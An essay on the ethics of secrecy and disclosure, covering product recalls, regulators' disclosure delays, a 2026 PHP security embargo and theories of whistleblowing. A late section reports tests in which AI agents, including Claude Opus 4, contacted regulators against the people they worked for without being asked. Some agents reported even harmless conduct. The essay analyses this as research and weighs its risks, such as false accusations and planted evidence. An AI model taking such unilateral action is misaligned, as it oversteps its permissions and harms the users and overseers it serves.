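These accounts of what the FDA knew can mostly be reconciled. The contractor was originally hired to sample the product in shops and find out whether a recall was necessary. The FDA could have known about the sampling without knowing that buyers were posing as customers to clear the shelves. Congressional staff said the company had produced no proof that the agency acknowledged the plan, according to The Tan Sheet's *J&J Delivers No Evidence FDA Knew Of "Phantom" Recall*. Telling a regulator only the harmless part of a plan provides no check, because it gives the regulator nothing to object to.

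Johnson & Johnson's slow-dissolving tablets weren't dangerous, which limited the harm. This also left the company no excuse for secrecy, because a notice about the defect was unlikely to start a panic. The secrecy caused much of the damage to the company. It gave Congress a reason to question earlier testimony, and the House Oversight Committee's hearing record includes the charge that the company had dictated how its contractors behaved, though it had suggested it didn't know what they were doing.

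The same company is also famous for a public recall. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, another McNeil painkiller. Johnson & Johnson withdrew about 31 million bottles, which cost it more than $100 million. James Burke, its chief executive at the time, later said that the FBI and the FDA had both advised against a national recall, the FBI because it might encourage the poisoner or imitators.

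The events don't quite support the story that has grown out of that recollection, in which a brave company told the truth against official advice. Officials may have opposed a national recall, but they were not asking anyone to keep quiet. The FDA had already told consumers to avoid the capsules, and Chicago's mayor had ordered Tylenol off the city's shelves. Johnson & Johnson first recalled particular batches, and withdrew the capsules nationwide only after a report of poisoned ones in California. The withdrawal was costly and probably right, but the poisonings were already front-page news, so the company had no secret to keep. In 2009 hardly anyone outside the company knew about the Motrin tablets, so that case was a better test of its openness.

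### Defibrillators that doctors could not easily replace

Guidant had a much better argument for silence. It made implantable defibrillators, which shock a dangerously irregular heartbeat back to normal. One model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit while delivering a shock and fail when the patient needed it. Guidant changed how it made the device in April and November 2002. It did not tell doctors about the flaw for more than three years (Meier, 2005, *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*), and it kept selling units of the old design.

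On March 14, 2005, a college student named Joshua Oukrop died of cardiac arrest with one of Guidant's older units in his chest. His doctors, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, met Guidant officials in May and learned that the company had corrected the problem three years before, according to The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant*. Guidant had considered a warning in January 2005. FDAnews' *Court Documents Show Guidant Waited to Warn Physicians, Patients of Device Hazards* describes a detailed letter to doctors that the company drafted but never sent. In June, Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices of three models.

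Guidant argued, roughly, that announcing the flaw would hurt more people than the short circuits, which were rare. Frightened patients would ask for replacement devices, which were the only way to remove the risk but required surgery that can cause infection or death. Hauser and Maron replied in the journal *Circulation* in 2005 that this decision belonged to patients and their doctors. A doctor knows how likely a particular patient is to need a shock, which a company can't tell from the average failure rate.

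The argument depends on the risk of a device failing and the risk of surgery to replace it. According to Medindia's *Guidant sold defective defibrillators with full knowledge*, Guidant projected in May 2005 that about 0.15% of the units would short-circuit and that 12% of those failures would be fatal or life-threatening. The best evidence on the risk of surgery comes from Gould and Krahn (2006), who studied 2,915 Canadian patients whose defibrillators had safety notices from various makers. Doctors replaced 533 of the devices. Thirty-one of those patients had major complications, and two died.

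| Outcome | Per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Short circuits that Guidant projected | 15 |
| Deaths or life-threatening events from them, by Guidant's estimate | about 2 |
| Major complications if every patient had a replacement | about 580 |
| Deaths if every patient had a replacement | about 38 |

Replacing every device would clearly have been a mistake. The surgery would have killed about 38 patients per 10,000, while leaving the devices in place would have killed 15 even if every short circuit had been fatal. Guidant was also right that some doctors would operate. If they replaced 18% of the devices, as the Canadian doctors did, about 7 patients per 10,000 would die from the surgery, more than Guidant's estimate for the short circuits but fewer than the worst case of 15. These figures are shaky because they rest on two deaths and on the company's own guess about how often a failure would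 be serious, and they leave the result for the average patient in doubt.

The answer could easily be different for individual patients. Someone whose heart needed frequent shocks faced a much higher risk from a faulty device than someone who had never needed a shock. A letter could have explained this, advised against routine replacement and let doctors identify the few patients who should have the operation. Others could have waited until the battery ran down and they needed a new device anyway. An expert panel that Guidant commissioned later concluded that the company had relied too much on engineers and too little on physicians, according to The Gray Sheet's *Guidant Focused On Trend Thresholds Instead Of Preventable Deaths*.

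The surgical argument also doesn't justify selling the old stock. A patient who received an uncorrected unit after April 2002 was going to have surgery anyway, so choosing the corrected version would have added no surgical risk. Health Care Renewal's *Guidant's Short Circuit, Reloaded* (2005) quotes Guidant's answer that the original was also "a highly reliable life-saving device". That was a good reason to prefer it to no defibrillator, but the doctor was choosing between two defibrillators, and only Guidant knew that one was better.

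Stephen Hammill, a heart specialist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that he feared the publicity had deterred people from discussing a defibrillator with their doctors. But they were reacting to a scandal about concealment as well as to the defect, so a letter disclosing the defect in 2002 might have frightened fewer people.

### When a regulator has to wait

Guidant decided alone how much the public should know. A regulator can overrule such a decision, but American law slows this for ordinary consumer goods such as treadmills and cots. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees these goods, may say about a named company's product. The commission must normally give the manufacturer at least 15 days to comment before it releases the information, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information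 is accurate and fair. If the company objects and the commission decides to publish anyway, the commission usually has to wait another five days, during which the company can sue to block publication. The commission can shorten these periods if it finds that public health and safety require it.

The section also gives extra protection to what companies report about possible defects. There is a reasonable case for both rules. A mistaken warning can ruin a small manufacturer, and a company may report a problem earlier if the report won't immediately become public. But while the regulator and the manufacturer discuss the evidence, parents who haven't been told of the possible danger go on using the cot.

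In April 2019 the commission and Fisher-Price warned parents about ten deaths in the Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper. Days later the magazine *Consumer Reports* linked the product to more than 30 deaths, using data the commission had released to it by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that same week. The speed of the recall suggests the higher death count mattered. Without the mistaken release, parents might have waited much longer for it under section 6(b).

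When a company won't cooperate, the commission's main option is to issue a *unilateral warning*. In April 2021 it urged people with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had pulled children underneath it and killed one. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. Less than three weeks later it recalled the machine, and its chief executive apologized for the first response. By 2025 the commission was issuing such warnings routinely, often about goods from overseas online sellers that had not agreed to a recall, and the practice continued into 2026. A warning can't give owners a refund, so an agreed recall is still better for them if it comes quickly.

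### Short secrecy while programmers prepare a repair

The strongest case for temporarily keeping a defect secret is in software. Anyone who reads about a flaw in a web server can use the description to break into servers that still have it. Programmers therefore often tell only a small group until a repair is ready, and then tell everyone. Luban's version of the publicity test fits this practice well, since the people who would exploit early publicity are criminals with no justifiable claim to it. Users do have a claim to early publicity, but until a repair exists they can do little except take their systems offline.

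Secrecy about a flaw needs an end date, or it can last indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days before it publishes the details. In 2025 it also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected. Users then know that a flaw exists and when the secrecy will end, but not what the flaw is.

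In October 2026 an embargo broke early on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer had seen the first signs of one of them in 2024. The security team considered several repairs, each with serious drawbacks. The team worked by consensus with no deadline to force a choice, nobody knew of a practical attack, and the work stalled for months at a time. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says that the team is changing its process so that a majority can decide.

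On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. The repair then became urgent, and programmers gave it in advance to the companies that distribute PHP and host websites on it. Close to 100 organizations were under the embargo, according to Barnes (2026) in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Including so many let most users update on the first day but also made a leak likely. If each of 100 organizations independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of breaking the embargo, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 63%.

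The release was due on October 22. On October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. The foundation brought the release forward by only one day because distributors were still packaging the fix, and an earlier release would have left many users with no easy way to install it (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026). At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread. About two hours later, decoy servers run by the security company OffSeq received the first request that looked like an attack (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

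At 07:41 the next morning, more than six hours before the release, the software company Chainguard published the repaired version. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks and that the usual guidelines permit early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the repair while other users were still waiting for it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

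Lorenc had grounds for his fear. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, and Amazon later reported some exploitation before the official release. But he was one of about a hundred people who could end the embargo, and the unilateralist's curse predicts mistakes in that situation. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) shows that the PHP team's public notice had reserved the right to release early if attacks began. Lorenc could have pressed the team to do so, and its members knew which distributors were ready.

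The widespread break-ins that people feared did not follow. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated them. By October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, and a researcher had seen 35 attacks succeed against decoy servers set up to be easy targets. There was still no public report of a successful attack on a real victim, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the embargo, which he thinks largely held, as well as luck and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Nobody can tell how much each contributed.

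Public disclosure did not protect every user, because the repair covered only recent versions of PHP. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive it. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had to correct seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete repair of the October flaws. Because the October flaws were public by then, website owners at least knew to look for the second repair, whereas owners of the 2005 Cobalt had no such warning.

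## Anonymous, confidential and open whistleblowing

Anyone at General Motors who knew about the stronger ignition switch could have warned drivers of the older cars by telling a regulator or a newspaper. *Whistleblowing* is the intentional disclosure of suspected illegal or unethical conduct, usually by someone inside the organization responsible. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest.

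Whistleblowers often keep their reports secret from their employer, just as a director planning a surprise dismissal keeps the plan secret. But the director also carries out the dismissal, whereas a whistleblower usually gives the evidence to someone else, who decides what to do about it.

### Who knows the name and who receives the report

In an *open* report, the whistleblower's name is available to everyone involved, including the accused. In a *confidential* report, only the recipient knows it. In an *anonymous* report, not even the recipient does. Any of these can be *internal*, staying within the organization, or *external*, going to a regulator, the police, a journalist or the public. A nurse who suspects a surgeon of operating while drunk could sign a complaint to the hospital's board, give her name to a medical regulator that promises to keep it secret, or send an unsigned letter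 to either.

People often call confidential reports anonymous. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) gives "Deep Throat", the FBI official who helped the *Washington Post* investigate Watergate, as an example of an anonymous source. The public didn't learn his name for over 30 years, but the reporter Bob Woodward knew he was Mark Felt, the bureau's second-in-command, and could judge what Felt was likely to know. The activists who broke into an FBI office in 1971 and posted its files to newspapers really were anonymous, so editors had to decide whether the files were genuine without knowing who had sent them.

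Some arrangements fall between anonymous and confidential reporting. Many company hotlines give an anonymous caller a case number, so an investigator can ask further questions without learning the caller's name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, but the informant must reveal their identity before collecting a reward.

A report's contents can also identify its author. If it quotes a meeting that twelve people attended, the employer has twelve suspects, and if only two of them objected at the meeting, the employer may suspect only those two. Some employers try to identify anonymous authors. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing a senior recruit. He failed, and British regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018 over the attempt. Staley thought the letter was an unfair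 personal attack on a colleague. Even if he was right, other employees had good reason to wonder what he would have done with the author's name.

### Why this secrecy is easier to justify

When someone acts covertly to halt a project or remove an executive, nobody has a chance to catch a false alarm beforehand. A report to a competent regulator keeps most of that protection. In the model of the choice between open and covert action, suppose that the regulator would catch the same share of false alarms as colleagues would. The cost of false alarms is then equal on both sides, and a secret report is better than open action if:

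*pH*(*s* + *b* − 1) > *T*

Here *s* is the chance that the regulator accepts a correct report and fixes the problem for good. With the same invented values as before, *s* must be above about 0.47, compared with 0.56 for someone who acts alone. If the regulator knows the business less well and catches only half as many false alarms as colleagues would, the threshold rises to about 0.51.

The employer's claim to advance notice is also weaker. A company that would use the warning to shred documents has no legitimate claim to it. American law sometimes requires such secrecy. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government must file the complaint under seal, and the company doesn't receive it for at least 60 days while the Department of Justice investigates. Judges often extend the period. Congress debated and published the rule, so contractors can know that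 such a complaint might exist.

The argument is much weaker for publication. A regulator can close an investigation of an innocent company, but newspaper readers will remember the accusation, and anyone the disclosure endangers is at risk as soon as it is published. Publication starts a discussion, but by then the information is already public, and whether to make it public may have been the most important question.

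Anonymity can also harm people who did nothing wrong. The accused can respond to a document but, without knowing who sent it, can't find out whether the sender holds a grudge. Colleagues may be wrongly suspected of writing the report.

### Preventing harm and ending complicity

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for going public. He was writing about engineers and the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. By the conditions that Lee reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

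1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public if they also have:

4. documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
5. strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The second and third conditions give the company a chance to correct the engineer or the product, but they are hard to combine with secrecy. An engineer who has argued with a supervisor, a vice-president and the board can't stay anonymous by sending an unsigned letter the following week, since everyone will know who wrote it. The conditions also give a dishonest company time to prepare. They work best when superiors are mistaken or slow to act, and worst when superiors are responsible for the wrongdoing.

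It is also odd that De George asks for documented evidence only from engineers who have a *duty* to speak. Read literally, this allows an engineer with poor evidence to go public after raising the concern inside the company without success. The people accused would want good evidence whether the engineer had a duty to speak or was only permitted to.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis argued that explaining whistleblowing by a duty to prevent harm doesn't fit what people know about actual whistleblowers. If the duty applies only when someone can prevent harm without unreasonable sacrifice, few whistleblowers have it, because most of them suffer heavily for what they do. Many reveal wrongs that aren't harms in the ordinary sense, and most fail to prevent the harm they report.

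Davis tests his alternative on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened, against his employer's wishes. It was too late to save the astronauts, so a theory about preventing harm can't easily explain why he had to testify.

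Under Davis's *complicity theory*, people must reveal what they learned through their work if they belong to the organization voluntarily, they correctly and justifiably believe that it is doing something seriously wrong, and their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. Boisjoly's knowledge was part of what Thiokol was presenting to the commission, so his silence would have helped to mislead it. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts this view, which bases the duty on the whistleblower's own involvement, with the view that the whistleblower must set off events that prevent harm.

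Defenders of the older theory reply that Davis misread it and his examples. They have a point about *Challenger*, because a false account of one accident makes another more likely. The main difficulty with the complicity theory is that it excuses bystanders. Suppose a cleaner finds proof in a bin that the company upstairs is selling contaminated baby food. The cleaner had no part in making it, so the theory gives no reason to tell anyone, even though babies will fall ill. The two theories are compatible, and a plausible view would accept both avoiding complicity and preventing harm as reasons to speak up. The difference matters for secrecy because someone who only wants to avoid complicity can often do so by resigning, while someone who wants to prevent harm has to make sure that another person hears the evidence and believes it.

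### Loyalty, accusation and the duties of a job

Bok treats whistleblowing as dissent that also breaches loyalty and accuses somebody. Each element brings its own obligation. As dissenters, whistleblowers should make sure they are right and that the matter is important. Because they are breaching loyalty to colleagues, they should try quieter methods first. Because they are accusing people, they owe those people fairness. Anonymity mostly affects this last obligation, because anonymously accusing a named colleague of theft is far more troubling than anonymously dissenting about a policy.

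According to Oxford University Press, Ronald Duska argued that a company is not something anyone can owe loyalty to, so whistleblowing involves no real moral conflict. This seems right about the company as a legal entity, but employees also make promises about confidential information and work with people who rely on them. These promises and relationships can create obligations even if employees owe the company no loyalty, though a promise of confidentiality is a poor reason to hide a serious crime.

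Bok's account explains why many writers regard whistleblowing as a last resort. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) raises the possibility that it is beyond the call of duty, since employers often demote, bully or dismiss whistleblowers, and some go to prison. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think the last-resort view leaves out something important, and in *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) they contrast it with the view that disclosure is an ordinary duty that helps an organization correct itself. Their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that reporting through an organization's own accountability practices is a duty, while an individual act of dissent may be praiseworthy but isn't required.

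*Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) develops the idea that anyone who holds an office has powers given for a purpose, and shares responsibility for noticing when colleagues use such powers for something else. A hospital accountant who finds payments to a company that doesn't exist should report them for the same reason that she reconciles the accounts. If reporting were this routine, it would need little courage or secrecy, so a company where most people report anonymously has probably not achieved this.

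The obvious objection to a duty to report is that power within organizations is unequal. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues, in reply to a related account of corruption by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, that disclosure should stay a last resort and that people lower in a hierarchy have less capacity to counteract its actions. A trainee and a finance director who see the same false invoice aren't equally able to challenge it. One answer is to vary the duty, so that the director must investigate while the trainee need only pass the invoice to someone safe. The organization then has to provide that person, because without a trustworthy recipient, a duty to report mainly shifts the blame for management's failures onto junior staff.

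### Unauthorized disclosure

Candice Delmas considers people who break the law to reveal state secrets, such as Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. She calls this *political vigilantism*, meaning that the whistleblower crosses the boundaries around state secrets in order to challenge how the state distributes or uses power. In a democracy this is normally wrong, since citizens have collectively decided who may keep which secrets. Delmas argues that three conditions can justify it:

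1. The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
2. The whistleblower has tried lawful means first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
3. The whistleblower takes serious precautions to limit the harm, including by choosing recipients carefully and editing the material.

Delmas doesn't treat these conditions as strictly necessary or sufficient. A policy can meet the first condition without being illegal. American judges disagreed about whether the National Security Agency's (NSA) mass collection of telephone records was lawful, but Delmas thinks Snowden, a contractor for the agency, only needed to show that the public should have known about it. Snowden made little attempt to use official channels. Delmas excuses this because four earlier NSA whistleblowers had used them and suffered for it. One of the four, Thomas Drake,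 complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees, and later passed unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped those charges just before the trial.

Manning is a harder case under the third condition. She gave WikiLeaks about 750,000 documents, including diplomatic cables that identified people who had spoken to American officials in confidence. At one minute per document, reading them all would have taken more than six years of full-time work, so she can't have known how releasing most of them would affect the people they named. Delmas concludes that this weakens the justification for the leak but doesn't necessarily defeat it, because the leak also told the public a great deal about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

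Critics reply that the whistleblower takes over a decision that belongs to elected officials. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because many people have access to the same secrets. Delmas answers that past leaks have mostly exposed failures that few people dispute, and that her second and third conditions almost eliminate the risk from misguided leakers. The first answer relies on famous cases, which are likely to be the good ones. The second would be stronger if someone other than the leaker checked the conditions. Snowden came closer to this than Manning did, because he let experienced journalists decide what to publish, although he chose the journalists himself.

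### Openness and punishment

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty." John Rawls set similar conditions for *civil disobedience*, a conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Rawls and Hugo Bedau thought that such an act could never be covert and that the authorities had to be warned in advance.

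Defenders of open civil disobedience argue that it is an appeal to the public, and that people can't easily understand an appeal from someone in hiding. Protesters who accept arrest show that they are serious, because few people go to prison for a whim. They also show respect for the legal system even while breaking one of its laws, which separates them from ordinary criminals and revolutionaries. The prospect of punishment also discourages people who have doubts, as in Oren Gross's model for emergencies.

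Of the requirements for civil disobedience, advance warning was the easiest to criticize. If activists tell the army when they plan to enter a missile base, soldiers will stop them at the fence, and nobody will hear their message. Some philosophers therefore accept secrecy beforehand if the person takes responsibility afterwards. Snowden copied the documents covertly, then named himself and defended what he had done, so on this view he engaged in civil disobedience even though he fled.

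Accepting punishment is also less reasonable when the punishment is extreme. A night in a cell is a bearable way to show sincerity, but Manning was sentenced to 35 years. Kimberley Brownlee adds that if a person had a moral right to disobey, the state shouldn't punish them for it at all. Delmas argues that whistleblowers don't need punishment to make their message clear, since the purpose of the act is to tell people something, and that exile or the loss of a career proves sincerity just as well. She also defends anonymous leaks, because whistleblowers and their families may suffer so much if the whistleblower is identified. In *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience* (2026), she classes unauthorized whistleblowing as *uncivil* disobedience and argues that uncivil acts can still be justified.

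A whistleblower's sincerity matters less than this debate suggests, because a sincere one can be wrong and a spiteful one can send a genuine photograph of a cracked machine guard. Anonymity is much easier to defend for documents than for testimony. If an investigator can check the evidence without relying on its sender, the sender's name adds little. But if the report contains only a claim that a manager ordered someone to falsify a test, the whole case may depend on who heard the order and whether they are honest.

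### Retaliation and internal reports

Delmas's defence of anonymity depends on how often whistleblowers suffer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

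This figure doesn't give the risk for an ordinary complaint. The frauds were large and public, the whistleblowers were describing their own treatment, and a worker whose manager quietly fixed a problem wouldn't appear in the sample. Surveys of ordinary employees also show a lot of retaliation, but the rates vary widely. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2017, and 79% said so in 2020. Treatment of employees probably didn't worsen that much in three years, so the answers may depend heavily on what people count as retaliation.

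Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that money encourages people to speak. In health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can claim a share of what it recovers under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many employees know about fraud and stay silent because they have too much to lose by speaking. A reward compensates them for that loss, and anonymity helps by reducing it.

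Companies have reasons to welcome internal reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports made through NAVEX's hotlines at more than a thousand American companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In a summary of the research, they wrote that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

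These results suggest that many reports are a sign of employees who expect someone to listen, rather than of a company with many problems. Stubben and Welch couldn't assign companies to receive more reports, so good management may explain both the reports and the smaller number of lawsuits. Even so, the findings count against the belief that an internal report is usually futile. They are weaker evidence about the most serious cases, in which the people who read the reports are committing the fraud.

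### How credible anonymous reports are

Investigators tend to trust anonymous reports less. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), Cynthia Guthrie, Carolyn Strand Norman and Jacob Rose asked heads of internal audit to assess an allegation of fraud. The participants found it less credible when its source was anonymous. The case was invented, so the experiment can't show whether they would have ignored a real allegation.

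Doubts about anonymous reports have some basis. In NAVEX's yearly figures, companies have repeatedly substantiated a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, typically by about ten percentage points. But the gap has several possible causes. Anonymous reporters may be more careless or malicious, or they may have equally good information that investigators can't confirm because nobody answers the follow-up questions. Investigators who expect an anonymous report to be false may also give up on it sooner, which would partly explain the low rate.

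A lower substantiation rate also doesn't make anonymous reports less useful overall. Suppose a company accepts only signed reports, receives 20 a year and confirms 10 of them. It then allows anonymity, receives another 30 a year and confirms 11 of those. The share it confirms falls from 50% to 42%, but it learns of more than twice as many real problems. It also investigates 19 more reports that it can't confirm, some of which may have hurt innocent people. A company therefore shouldn't judge its hotline by the substantiation rate alone.

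Confidential reports avoid much of this trade-off. The recipient can question the whistleblower, assess their motives and return months later with a new document, all without the employer knowing the name. But the whistleblower has to trust the recipient, and an internal recipient works for the same employer. Someone who doubts that person can start anonymously through a two-way hotline and give a name after seeing how the investigator behaves, but can't become anonymous again after giving it.

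### An AI agent that contacts outsiders

AI agents can now read a company's files and send its email, so an agent may come across apparent fraud during another task. If it reports this to a regulator without asking anyone, it has blown the whistle on the people it works for. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) connects this possibility with older research on robots that reject orders. Reporting a user goes further than refusing an order, because it prompts other people to act against the user instead of only withholding the machine's help.

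Anthropic reported whistleblowing by an AI model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked inside an invented pharmaceutical company whose managers were falsifying clinical trial data. Its instructions told it to act boldly in the service of values such as integrity and public welfare. The model emailed the evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration without anyone asking it to. Anthropic said that earlier models had sometimes done similar things, but that this one did so more readily. It warned that such reports could be mistaken if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information.

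Later tests support that warning. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses AI models to test other models in simulated situations, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models were following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than trying to reduce harm. Models were also more likely to report when they had more freedom to act.

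In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues staged misconduct in a range of realistic settings and found that how often agents reported it differed widely between model families. Agents reported much more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A human whistleblower's decision also depends on circumstances, but it would be worrying if an accountant's willingness to call the police depended on their workload.

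Anthropic has since told its models not to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The January 2026 version accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once a model has exhausted its other options. For now, it asks Claude to basically rule this out because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude may raise concerns with the people it is working for, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has opened to it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this can fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

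Errors are a much larger problem for an AI model than for one employee because the model has so many more conversations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model carries out ten million tasks a day, 100 of which involve serious wrongdoing, and correctly reports 90 of those. If it also wrongly reports one in every 10,000 innocent tasks, it will make about 1,000 false accusations a day, and only about 8% of its reports will be right. Regulators would soon stop reading them. Every copy of the model would also tend to make the same mistakes, unlike employees at different companies.

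An AI agent usually has less information than an employee. It may see one folder of documents and have no way to ask a colleague what they mean. Someone could plant false evidence to make it accuse a rival. Testers also invent frauds to see how it responds, so a model that has learned to suspect tests may treat a real crime as one. And if people expected an AI model to report them, they might stop telling it about their doubts, including those it could have helped them resolve.

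The argument for reporting is the harm it could prevent. In the example, 90 serious wrongs a day continue because the model doesn't report them, and if one is a falsified drug trial, patients may die. The model may be the only witness. Frauds often come to light because they require the help of many people, one of whom eventually objects. If a company replaces twenty clerks with software that never reports anything outside the company, it loses twenty people who might have reported a fraud.

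Theories of human whistleblowing give an AI agent less freedom to blow the whistle than a person. An employee's anonymity is justified mainly by the risk of retaliation, and an AI agent has no career or family to protect. An agent that refuses to continue has ended its part in the wrong, so complicity gives it no further reason to report. De George's conditions would require it to report to its superiors first. Ceva and Bocchiola's argument applies most directly, because a company can make reporting part of an agent's job by naming a person to receive its concerns. That person can read the rest of the files and talk to the people involved before accusing anyone.

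An internal channel fails if the executives who receive the reports are behind the fraud. The agent could instead report to an outside reviewer, under a rule that the company announces to its staff and customers. The reviewer would have to discard many false alarms, but could do so before they reached the police or the press. Because its users would know about the rule, the agent would no longer be acting covertly, even if nobody knew which conversations it had reported.

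## AI company employees who take safety concerns outside

Employees of AI companies can usually check a suspicion more thoroughly than an AI agent can. They have more difficulty showing outsiders what they found, because evidence of danger is often confidential for good reasons. If a researcher finds instructions that make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, a sceptical outsider will ask to see them, but the same instructions would help someone who wanted to poison people. Details of a new model design may prove that nobody can monitor the model properly, but rivals would pay for them. In such cases, a warning with enough evidence to be effective may also leak information that should stay confidential.

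Leaks can hurt safety work too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misconduct. In September 2026 the news site The Information published an article about an OpenAI technique that reportedly made this harder. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the article undermined an effort to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

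Employees can avoid revealing secrets by giving only their opinion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public under his own name, in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His letter also united three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, as The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports. But readers have little to check in a general warning, and other insiders may disagree with it.

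Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how to prepare for AGI, left in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he complained that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also thought people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype. Employees who leave can speak more freely, but they no longer see new evidence from inside the company.

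### Exit agreements, a dismissal and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and never to mention the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

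The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in *Vox*. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents with similar provisions and his signature. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

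The ban on mentioning the promise did more harm than an ordinary confidentiality clause because it made the agreement what Pozen calls a deep secret, one that outsiders had no reason to suspect existed. They could see that few former employees criticized OpenAI, but they didn't know that some had agreed not to, so they could mistake the silence for approval.

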